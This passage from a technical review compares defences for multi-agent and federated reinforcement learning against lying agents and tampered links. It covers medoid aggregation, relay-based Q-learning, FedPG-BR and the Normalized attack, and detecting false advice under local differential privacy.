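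In 2022, Bhowmick, Shabbir and colleagues, in *Resilient Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning Using Medoid and Soft-medoid Based Aggregation*, used the medoid instead. This is the received vector with the smallest total distance to the others. For the single numbers 1, 2, 3, 10 and 100 it is 3, the same as the median. They also tried a soft-medoid, a weighted average in which the weight of vector $i$ is proportional to

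$$e^{-D_i/T}$$

where $D_i$ is its total distance to the others and $T$ is a setting called the temperature. At a very low temperature this is the medoid, and at a very high one it is the plain mean. With $T = 10$, the five numbers give 3.4, and the false 100 has practically no weight. A smaller lie works better. If the attacker reports 12 instead of 100, it gets about 8% of the weight and the result rises to 4.1.

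Bhowmick and colleagues prove that the result stays finite, however extreme the false values, as long as most of an agent's neighbourhood (including the agent) is healthy. This guarantee is weak because a finite value can still be badly wrong. They prove convergence only when there is no attack.

Eight agents learned to control simulated bodies, each in its own environment. One attack targeted teams that used the mean, and the other, teams that used the median by position. Both altered what one agent sent in order to mislead another. On the running task, the soft-medoid gave the highest average reward under both attacks, while the medoid's performance fell. Neither attack was designed to defeat medoids, so a better-informed attacker might do more damage.

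The network in this test was also very sparse, and four of the eight agents had only one neighbour. Each of these four agents combined just two vectors, its own and its neighbour's. Two vectors are always equally far from each other, so the medoid is a tie and the soft-medoid is the plain mean. These agents therefore had no protection if their neighbour was compromised.

### Comparing copies instead of discarding extremes

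Lee and Panagou's Q-learning method of April 2026 does not judge a value by how unusual it is. It checks whether enough neighbours pass on the same value. In each step, the agents do the following:

1. Each agent sends its neighbours its Q-value for the current state and action, with its identity number.
2. Each agent drops any message with its own number, and any number that appears more than once. It sends the remaining list to its neighbours.
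3. For every other agent, it counts how many copies of each value it has received. It accepts a value only if it has at least $3F+1$ identical copies.
4. It uses the accepted values in the ordinary QD-learning update.

$F$ is now the number of links the attacker can alter in each round of messages. With $F = 1$, the link altered in the first round can give two agents a false value, which they then pass on as received. In the second round, the attacker alters one link to the receiver. The receiver therefore gets at most three false copies, so four identical copies must be genuine.

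The true value must also arrive by at least four routes. The attacker can spoil up to three, so two agents need at least seven routes between them, counting shared neighbours and any direct link. In general they need at least $6F+1$. Every pair of agents in the network must have either at least $6F+1$ such routes or none, and the pairs with enough routes must connect the whole team.

The "or none" part keeps influence balanced. If two agents had five routes between them, the attacker could let the first accept the second's value while stopping the second from accepting the first's. Trimming creates the same kind of imbalance, as when every agent used the 10 but only the agent holding the 1 used the 1. Because Lee and Panagou's method avoids this imbalance, it is equivalent to ordinary QD-learning on a different network, and all agents' values converge to the exact optimum.

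Such networks are easy to check but need many links. One way to build one is to link $6F+1$ agents to every other agent. In a team of ten with $F = 1$, seven agents are fully linked, which uses 42 of the 45 possible links. Tolerating two altered links per round takes at least 14 agents. An agent with nine neighbours sends up to 81 values in the second round, compared with nine in the first.

Lee and Panagou simulated a team of ten robots that had to finish six tasks in order, choosing which pair of robots to send in each state. Each robot had private costs drawn at random between 0 and 50. In each round, the attacker altered one link to deliver a Q-value of 10,000. With the new method, all agents learned the best pair for every task, whereas with Xie and colleagues' older trimming rule, they chose the wrong pair in four of the six states.

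This task was probably hard for trimming. For any pair, the robots left at home have no cost, so at most two of the ten report a cost. Trimming is likely to discard those values because they stand out. The difference might be much smaller in a task where the robots had similar costs.

The method assumes that every agent is honest and that only the links are under attack, so it would not have protected Hossain and La's teams, whose attackers were robots. The exact result doesn't contradict Hairi and colleagues' proof, because a team of honest agents doesn't have to decide whose rewards to leave out.

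### The actor-critic version

In September, *Fully Byzantine-Resilient Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Lee and Panagou, 2026) extended the idea to actor-critic agents, which can handle tasks too large for a Q-table. These agents relay the parameters of their critics and their models of the team's reward. For each sender, an agent accepts the most common version it has received if there are enough copies.

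The network needs fewer routes and links. Connected pairs must have at least $r$ routes between them, where $r$ is more than $2F$, and all other pairs must have at most $r - 2F - 1$. The agent then needs $r - F$ identical copies. With $F = 1$, three routes and two copies are enough, compared with seven and four in April, and 24 links are enough for a ten-agent team instead of 42. Part of this reduction comes from assuming a weaker attacker, because $F$ now limits the total number of altered transmissions across both rounds, whereas in April the attacker could alter $F$ links in each round.

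If the estimates are linear, the critics and reward models converge to the same values as without an attack. As is normal for actor-critic methods, the policies settle at a local equilibrium, which may not be the best policy overall. The proof does not need to assume that the behaviour of malicious agents settles, because there are none. The attacker can change its choice of links and messages at any time, within its limit.

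In the test, ten agents with small neural networks learned to form a circle around a landmark. The attacker altered one or two transmissions to or from the first agent, adding an offset to every parameter. Training lasted 10,000 episodes with five random seeds, and the communication network changed every 20 episodes. Agents using the relay method earned about as much reward as agents using plain averaging with no attack. Agents earned less with plain averaging under attack, with trimming by position, and with Figura and colleagues' projection method.

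The networks were robust enough for the projection method's guarantee to apply, so missing links can't explain its lower reward. But the comparison still favours the relay method, because every agent in the test was honest. The trimming and projection methods are also designed to work when some agents lie, which the test didn't measure.

### Rules for a server

With a trusted federated server, it doesn't matter how the network is connected. A malicious agent usually can't harm the others through its actions, because each agent trains separately.

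Fan, Ma and colleagues introduced FedPG-BR in 2021. The server finds a median of the agents' updates and averages those close to it in both direction and size. It then combines this average with an update from its own practice runs. The researchers proved that the method converges if fewer than half of the agents are faulty or malicious, and that each agent needs less experience as the team grows.

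*Provably Robust Federated Reinforcement Learning* presents an attack on this defence. Earlier attacks tried to move the combined update as far as possible, which isn't always harmful. If the honest update is (1, 0), pushing it to (3, 0) moves it 2 units, but the team still heads the right way. Pushing it to (0, 1) moves it only about 1.4 units but turns it by 90 degrees, so the team makes no progress in the right direction. The Normalized attack maximizes this turn. The attacker starts from a normal-looking update, adds a push against the honest average, and adjusts the strength of the push and then the size of the update by trial and error. The attacker has to know the server's aggregation rule and, in the strongest version, also sees every agent's update.

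The tests covered pole balancing, a pendulum and a simulated spacecraft landing. They included the Normalized attack, agents that acted at random, agents that sent random noise, and two earlier attacks that craft false updates. Only the Normalized attack harmed FedPG-BR.

In the ensemble defence described earlier, groups of agents train separate policies that vote on each action. If actions are continuous, such as how hard to push, the ensemble takes the geometric median of the proposed actions, which is the point with the smallest total distance to all of them. Each group can use any aggregation rule internally. With every robust rule tested, the ensemble's reward under attack was close to that of plain averaging with no attack.

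The proof covers far fewer attackers than the experiments. Each attacker can corrupt only one group, so for continuous actions the proof bounds how far an attack can move the chosen action when there are fewer attackers than half the number of groups. With 30 agents in five groups, it covers at most two attackers, while the pole-balancing test had 12. The good result in that test therefore depended on the rules inside the groups as well as on the vote.

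More groups would strengthen the guarantee. Fifteen groups of two would tolerate seven attackers, and 30 groups of one would tolerate 14. But each group would have less shared experience to learn from, and agents in groups of one would learn alone. When groups vote between separate actions, the number of corrupted groups needed to change the result also depends on the margin. Two corrupted groups can't overturn a 5–0 vote, but one can overturn a 3–2 vote.

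### The rules compared

The guarantees for the consensus methods cover the final result of learning but not how long it takes, so they do not bound the slowdown factor, even where that result is exact.

| Rule | Threat model | Attackers tolerated | Exact optimum or neighbourhood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain mean | Lying agents | None | Neither |
| Median of single values | Lying agents | Fewer than half of the values | Neither; the result stays within the honest range |
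| Trimmed mean (Hairi and colleagues) | Lying agents, all linked to each other | $F$, with at least $3F+1$ agents | Neither; honest agents agree, but the value may keep moving |
| Trimmed Q-learning (Xie and colleagues) | Lying agents | $F$, in a (2F+1)-robust network | Neighbourhood |
| Projection and trimming (Figura and colleagues) | Lying agents whose behaviour settles | $F$, in a (2F+1)-robust network | Neighbourhood of a local optimum |
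| Medoid and soft-medoid (Bhowmick and colleagues) | Lying neighbours | Fewer than half of a neighbourhood, counting the agent itself | Neither; values stay finite |
| Relayed Q-values (Lee and Panagou, April 2026) | Altered links, all agents honest | $F$ links per round, with $6F+1$ routes | Exact optimum |
| Relayed parameters (Lee and Panagou, September 2026) | Altered links, all agents honest | $F$ transmissions per step, with more than $2F$ routes | Same estimates as without an attack; policies reach a local equilibrium |
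| FedPG-BR (Fan and colleagues) | Lying agents, honest server | Fewer than half of the agents | Converges, but not necessarily to the best policy |
| Ensemble (*Provably Robust Federated Reinforcement Learning*) | Lying agents, honest server | Fewer than half the number of groups, for continuous actions | Neither; actions stay close to those without an attack |

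## Detecting false advice when messages carry privacy noise

An aggregation rule such as a median limits the effect of false values without identifying them. A detector tries to identify false values so that the advisee can discard them and perhaps stop asking the robots that sent them. Detection is harder when honest advisors add noise to their messages for privacy.

### A threshold and its two errors

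Hossain and La consider about the simplest detector possible. The advisee keeps a historical value $Q_0$ for each state and move, and raises an alarm if a received value $Q$ is further from it than a threshold $\tau$:

$$|Q - Q_0| > \tau$$

Suppose the historical value is 6 and the threshold is 2, so the detector accepts anything from 4 to 8. An honest robot that has just found a shorter route sends 8.5 and sets off a false alarm. An attacker sends 4.2 and goes undetected.

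Widening the threshold makes the advisee reject less honest advice but accept more false advice. Suppose an advisee receives 900 honest values and 100 false ones. A narrow threshold might flag 45 of the honest values and 60 of the false ones, so 43% of its alarms would be wrong. A wider one might flag 9 honest values and 30 false ones, so the advisee would accept 70 false values instead of 40.

The historical value also goes out of date. In the grid world, a robot's entry for the last move into the goal climbs from 0 to about 6.5 over its first ten arrivals, so an honest advisor that has reached the goal ten times looks like an attacker to a robot that has just started.

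### Local differential privacy

Advisors add noise to the Q-values they share because those values can reveal private information. In a test by Hossain and colleagues, an advisee that kept asking for unprotected Q-values could infer an advisor's movements about 70% of the time within 3,000 episodes.

Under local differential privacy, each advisor randomizes its own message before sending it. The formal condition is

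$$P[R(x) \in Y] \le e^{\varepsilon}\, P[R(x') \in Y]$$

where $R(x)$ is the message an advisor sends when its true value is $x$, $x'$ is any other value it might have held, and $Y$ is any set of possible messages. The number $\varepsilon$ is the privacy budget, and a smaller budget means stronger privacy. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, no message is more than 1.11 times as likely under one true value as under another, so the advisee learns very little from it. With $\varepsilon = 1$ the limit is 2.7 times, and with $\varepsilon = 10$ it is about 22,000 times, which is hardly any protection.

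The condition is commonly met by adding Laplace noise, which is as often positive as negative and is usually small. Its scale is $b = \Delta/\varepsilon$, where $\Delta$ is the largest possible difference between two true values. The chance that the noise exceeds $t$ in either direction is $e^{-t/b}$. Hossain and La's shared values lie between −1.5 and 10, so $\Delta$ is 11.5. The table assumes that an honest advisor's true value equals the historical one, so only noise separates them.

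| Privacy budget $\varepsilon$ | Noise scale $b$ | Honest messages more than 3 points off | Threshold for 1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.15 | 7% | 5.3 |
| 5 | 2.3 | 27% | 10.6 |
| 1 | 11.5 | 77% | 53 |
| 0.1 | 115 | 97% | 530 |

At $\varepsilon = 5$, the threshold that keeps false alarms down to 1% is already almost as wide as the whole range of Q-values.

Hossain and La redraw the noise until the message falls within the range. This keeps absurd values out of the Q-tables but makes the noise lopsided, because an advisor whose true value is 10, the top of the range, can only send something lower. Their published algorithm also adds less noise than their formula requires. With $\varepsilon$ set to 1, the formula gives a scale of 11.5, but the algorithm multiplies this by the learning rate of 0.1. The resulting scale, 1.15, is what the formula gives for $\varepsilon = 10$. If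 they ran the algorithm as published, their robots had much weaker privacy than the paper states.

### How noise could hide an attacker

Hossain and La's argument goes as follows:

1. Honest advisors add noise, so their messages stray further from the historical value.
2. The old threshold therefore sets off many false alarms.
3. To stop these, the operator multiplies the threshold by some factor $\kappa$.
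4. The detector can't tell noise from lies, so an attacker can now stray by $\kappa\tau$ instead of $\tau$.
5. Stronger privacy needs more noise, which needs a looser threshold, which lets through larger false values.

Suppose a robot's best move is worth 8 and its second-best is worth 5. With a threshold of 2, an attacker can report values as low as 6 for the best move and as high as 7 for the other, which changes the gap from 3 points to −1. If the operator triples the threshold to 6, the attacker can report 2 and 10 (the top of the range), and the gap becomes −8.

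The first two steps are arithmetic. The third is a choice, since an operator could keep the tight threshold and accept losing some honest advice. At $\varepsilon = 10$, a threshold of 3 would reject only 7% of honest advice, which may be acceptable. At $\varepsilon = 1$ it would reject 77%, leaving little reason to ask for advice at all. The fourth step holds only for a detector that judges each message on its own.

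### Was any detector under strain?

Hossain and La demonstrate the argument on 100 random values. Adding privacy noise raised the number of outliers, and loosening the threshold lowered it again. False values then increased the overall error without adding outliers. This confirms that the effect exists, but random numbers have no history, and nobody can check them by trying a move. Counting outliers is also a weak test because it can miss obvious differences. With a threshold of 5, ten values scattered around zero and ten values that all equal 4 both contain no outliers.

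The learning experiment, in which teams with 20% and 40% attackers took longer to learn, doesn't show how well the detector works. The parameter table lists a threshold of 100 and a loosened one of 100,000. Two values between −1.5 and 10 can't differ by more than 11.5, so a detector with either threshold would never have flagged anyone.

These numbers are probably limits on state visits, not detection thresholds. The parameter table in *BRNES* gives the same two numbers, under the same symbols, as the minimum and maximum numbers of visits to a state between which a robot may ask for advice. If Hossain and La carried them over, their paper doesn't give the detector's settings. Either way, they report steps, rewards, convergence and the strength of the poisoning, but no counts of alarms. Their slowdown figures measure the harm from false values that stay within the reward range, but don't show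 that the attack got past a working detector.

The experiment also doesn't show that privacy noise made the attack worse. Every reported result uses $\varepsilon = 1$, and none comes from a team with the same attackers but no noise. Hossain and La expect a smaller $\varepsilon$ to increase the attacker's gains, which is plausible but untested there. Hossain and colleagues did vary $\varepsilon$, and with 30% attackers their team converged more slowly at 0.01 than at 1. But more noise also makes honest advice worse, so this comparison can't show whether the noise strengthened the attack. A proper test would need four teams, with and without noise and with and without attackers, and a detector tuned to the same false-alarm rate in each.

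### Detectors in federated learning

Hossain and colleagues did test detectors in a 2025 study of federated learning. The evidence comes from a different kind of learning, because participants fit a shared model to recorded data (here, household electricity use) instead of learning by trial and error. Each participant added noise to its update before sending it to the server. One detector compared each update with the average of the others, a second compared the updates' errors on test data, and a third combined the two checks. The table shows the detectors' accuracy at $\varepsilon = 0.7$ against attackers who sent random values and an attack that adjusted its strength during training.

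| Detector | Malicious participants | Accuracy against random values | Accuracy against the adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from the average | 30% | 92.2% | 85.4% |
| Error on test data | 10% | 86.8% | 74.2% |
| Both checks | 10% | 94.6% | 80.8% |

The adaptive attack clearly made detection harder, but accuracy is hard to interpret when most participants are honest. If it means the share of updates classified correctly, then with 10% malicious participants, a detector that never raised an alarm would score 90%. One that scored 74.2% must have wrongly flagged honest updates making up at least 15.8% of the total. Much of the drop in accuracy may therefore have come from false alarms rather than missed attacks.

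The study compares two attacks at one privacy level, so it too does not show how much the noise helped. Hossain and colleagues propose a defensive program that uses Q-learning to raise or lower $\varepsilon$, balancing privacy against the attack's likely effect. Their results mainly show that the program's Q-values settle, rather than how much harm it prevents.

*On Evaluating the Poisoning Robustness of Federated Learning under Local Differential Privacy* (2025) tests a wider range of settings, with three privacy mechanisms, three datasets and two types of neural network. Its attacks either destabilized training or significantly reduced accuracy. Some versions also kept their updates within the limits set by robust aggregation rules, so those rules did not reliably stop the attacks. A later paper, *Your Privacy My Cloak* (2026), deals with backdoors.

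A federated server can compare all the updates from the same round and may have its own test data. A robot asking for advice has neither advantage, so if detectors perform poorly on the server, a robot's detector will probably do no better.

### Looking for a steady bias

Averaging many messages reduces honest noise, but not a lie that always shifts values in the same direction. For example, an attacker could copy the honest noise for $\varepsilon = 10$ and add 2 points to every value. If we ignore the limits on the range, a threshold of 5.3 flags about 3% of the attacker's messages and 1% of honest ones, so the advisee can learn almost nothing from a single message. After 25 messages about the same entry, an honest advisor's average error will usually be within 0.65 of zero, while the attacker's will be close to 2.

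For the 2-point bias to stand out by four standard errors, the advisee needs about 11 messages. Halving $\varepsilon$ doubles the noise and raises the number to about 42. A more refined method is the log-likelihood-ratio test, which Hossain and colleagues say an earlier study proposed against such attacks. The advisee uses it to compare how probable each message would be from an attacker and from an honest advisor. In this example, a message 3 points too high is 5.7 times as probable from the attacker, while one 1 point too low is 5.7 times as probable from an honest advisor. Multiplying these ratios over many messages soon distinguishes the two clearly, if the advisee has guessed the attacker's bias roughly right.

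An attacker could evade a check on the overall average by raising some values and lowering others, so the advisee would have to check each entry separately. The advisor's answer limit may still allow this. Each answer covers all four moves, so 11 answers for each of 100 cells makes 1,100. An advisor limited to 10,000 answers can give each of its nine peers 1,111.

A bigger difficulty is knowing what the average should be. Q-values change throughout training, so old messages are a poor guide to current ones. Noise that stays within a fixed range is also biased, even when the sender is honest. With the smaller noise scale, 1.15, an honest value of 10 averages about 8.85 after noise is added, and the test has to allow for this. A robot can use its own experience as a reference for moves it makes often, but it has no good reference for moves it rarely makes, and false advice can shift the entries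 for those moves furthest. If it takes the reference from earlier advice instead, an attacker can gradually shift that too.

Averaging also undermines the privacy that the noise was meant to provide, because it would reveal an honest advisor's true values too. *More Than Privacy* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2020) gives the general rule that privacy budgets add up over repeated messages about the same data, so 11 messages with $\varepsilon = 1$ each guarantee only $\varepsilon = 11$ in total. Budgets for messages about separate data don't add up in this way. An advisee that needs more messages to catch a liar therefore also learns more about everyone else.

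### Noise that the advisee adds

Noise can also hinder attackers. *Differentially Private Malicious Agent Avoidance in Multiagent Advising Learning* (Ye, Zhu and colleagues, 2020) adds Laplace noise to the rewards that an advisee uses to choose its advisors. The paper reports that this reduces the impact of malicious agents without identifying them.

All four authors of that paper also worked on Zhu and colleagues' survey, which explains the idea using a related method called the exponential mechanism. An advisee picks an advisor with score $q$ with a probability proportional to

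$$e^{\varepsilon q / 2\Delta}$$

where $\Delta$ is the most that one agent could change a score. Suppose scores run from 0 to 10, so $\Delta = 10$, and the advisee is choosing among two honest advisors that score 8 and one attacker. The table shows how often it picks the attacker in two situations.

| Privacy budget $\varepsilon$ | Attacker's score is 2 | Attacker has earned or faked a score of 10 |
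|---|---|---|
| No noise (always pick the best) | 0% | 100% |
| 10 | 2% | 58% |
| 5 | 10% | 45% |
| 1 | 27% | 36% |

An attacker that gives good advice until it tops the ranking gets all the requests without noise, but only some of them with noise. However, noise also sends some requests to an attacker with a bad record. At $\varepsilon = 1$ the advisee is close to choosing at random, and a fully random choice would give the attacker 33% in both columns.

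The same mathematics helps when an advisee chooses an advisor and hurts in Hossain and La's case because a different agent adds the noise. In the first case, the advisee adds it after the attacker has done whatever it can to its own score, and the attacker can't undo it. In Hossain and La's case, each advisor adds noise to protect its own messages. Nothing makes a dishonest advisor do this properly, so it can send any value that honest noise might have produced.

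Hossain and colleagues object that the method of Ye and colleagues fails against a strategic attacker. But they didn't test that method; they compared *BRNES* with differential advising, a different proposal from the same group. The objection has some merit, because an advisee that picks a dishonest advisor still has to decide what to do with the advice. Zhu and colleagues list the inability to identify malicious agents as the method's disadvantage, so an attacker can keep trying for as long as the agents communicate. But the survey also reports that the method gives better rewards and faster convergence, with fewer messages, than having agents ask all their neighbours. A team could use noisy selection together with a check on the messages.

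### What no detector can rule out

Cheu, Smith and Ullman (2019), in *Manipulation Attacks in Local Differential Privacy*, prove that some manipulation is undetectable from the messages alone. Their simplest case is a survey in which each participant holds +1 or −1, sends the true answer with probability 0.55, and otherwise sends the opposite. This meets the privacy condition with $\varepsilon$ of about 0.2. An honest message equals, on average, a tenth of the true answer, so the organizer has to multiply the average message by ten to estimate the true average.

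That also multiplies the effect of lies. Suppose 10,000 people take part and their true answers are evenly split, so the average should be 0. If 500 of them, or 5%, always send +1, the estimate rises to about 0.5, as if the population were split 75 to 25. If the same 500 pretended to hold +1 but followed the randomizing procedure, the estimate would rise only to 0.05.

In general, $m$ dishonest participants out of $n$ can shift the result by about $m/n$ if they lie about their data, but by about $m/(\varepsilon n)$ if they choose their messages freely. Cheu and colleagues show that no method of combining the messages can avoid this, because the manipulated messages look like honest ones from a different population. The damage is worse when there are many possible answers and also depends on the protocol. Some popular protocols allow far more manipulation than necessary. The best ones cut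 each message down to a single bit, which limits what an attacker can send.

The proof applies when there are at least 931 participants, at most an eighth of them are dishonest, and each sends only one message. It doesn't cover ten robots that advise each other thousands of times. A robot can also make the suggested move and see what happens, which the survey's organizer can't do.

The mechanism behind the proof does appear in small teams, though. Hossain and colleagues' advisors randomize their advice by mixing up the Q-values of a state's four moves. With $\varepsilon = 1$ split across the four values, an advisor following their formula sends the correct value for a move only 30% of the time and otherwise sends one of the other three. If the true values are 8, 5, 4 and 2, an honest advisor sends 4.97 on average for the best move and 4.57 for the worst, which shrinks the gap between them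 from 6 to 0.4. An attacker that skipped the randomizing and always swapped those two values would create a gap of 6 in the wrong direction, enough to cancel out 15 honest advisors. A neighbour zone contains only about four robots, so the advisee's main protection is the 0.85 weight it gives its own Q-values.

Hossain and La's advisees use the noisy values without scaling them up, which avoids amplifying the attacker's false advice but leaves honest advice less accurate. With the full noise for $\varepsilon = 1$, an advisor whose true value is 8 would send about 5.0 on average, close to the middle of the range. To correct for this, an advisee would have to scale up the differences between messages, including false messages.

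Cheu and colleagues suggest preventing participants from skipping the randomizing step, for example with software that proves it ran the prescribed procedure. Alternatively, they suggest using cryptography to hide participants' data with less noise from each. Either might suit a fleet whose owner controls the software on every robot. A compromised robot could still feed a false Q-value into a correctly working randomizer, but it would then have no more influence than any other robot that lies about what it has learned.
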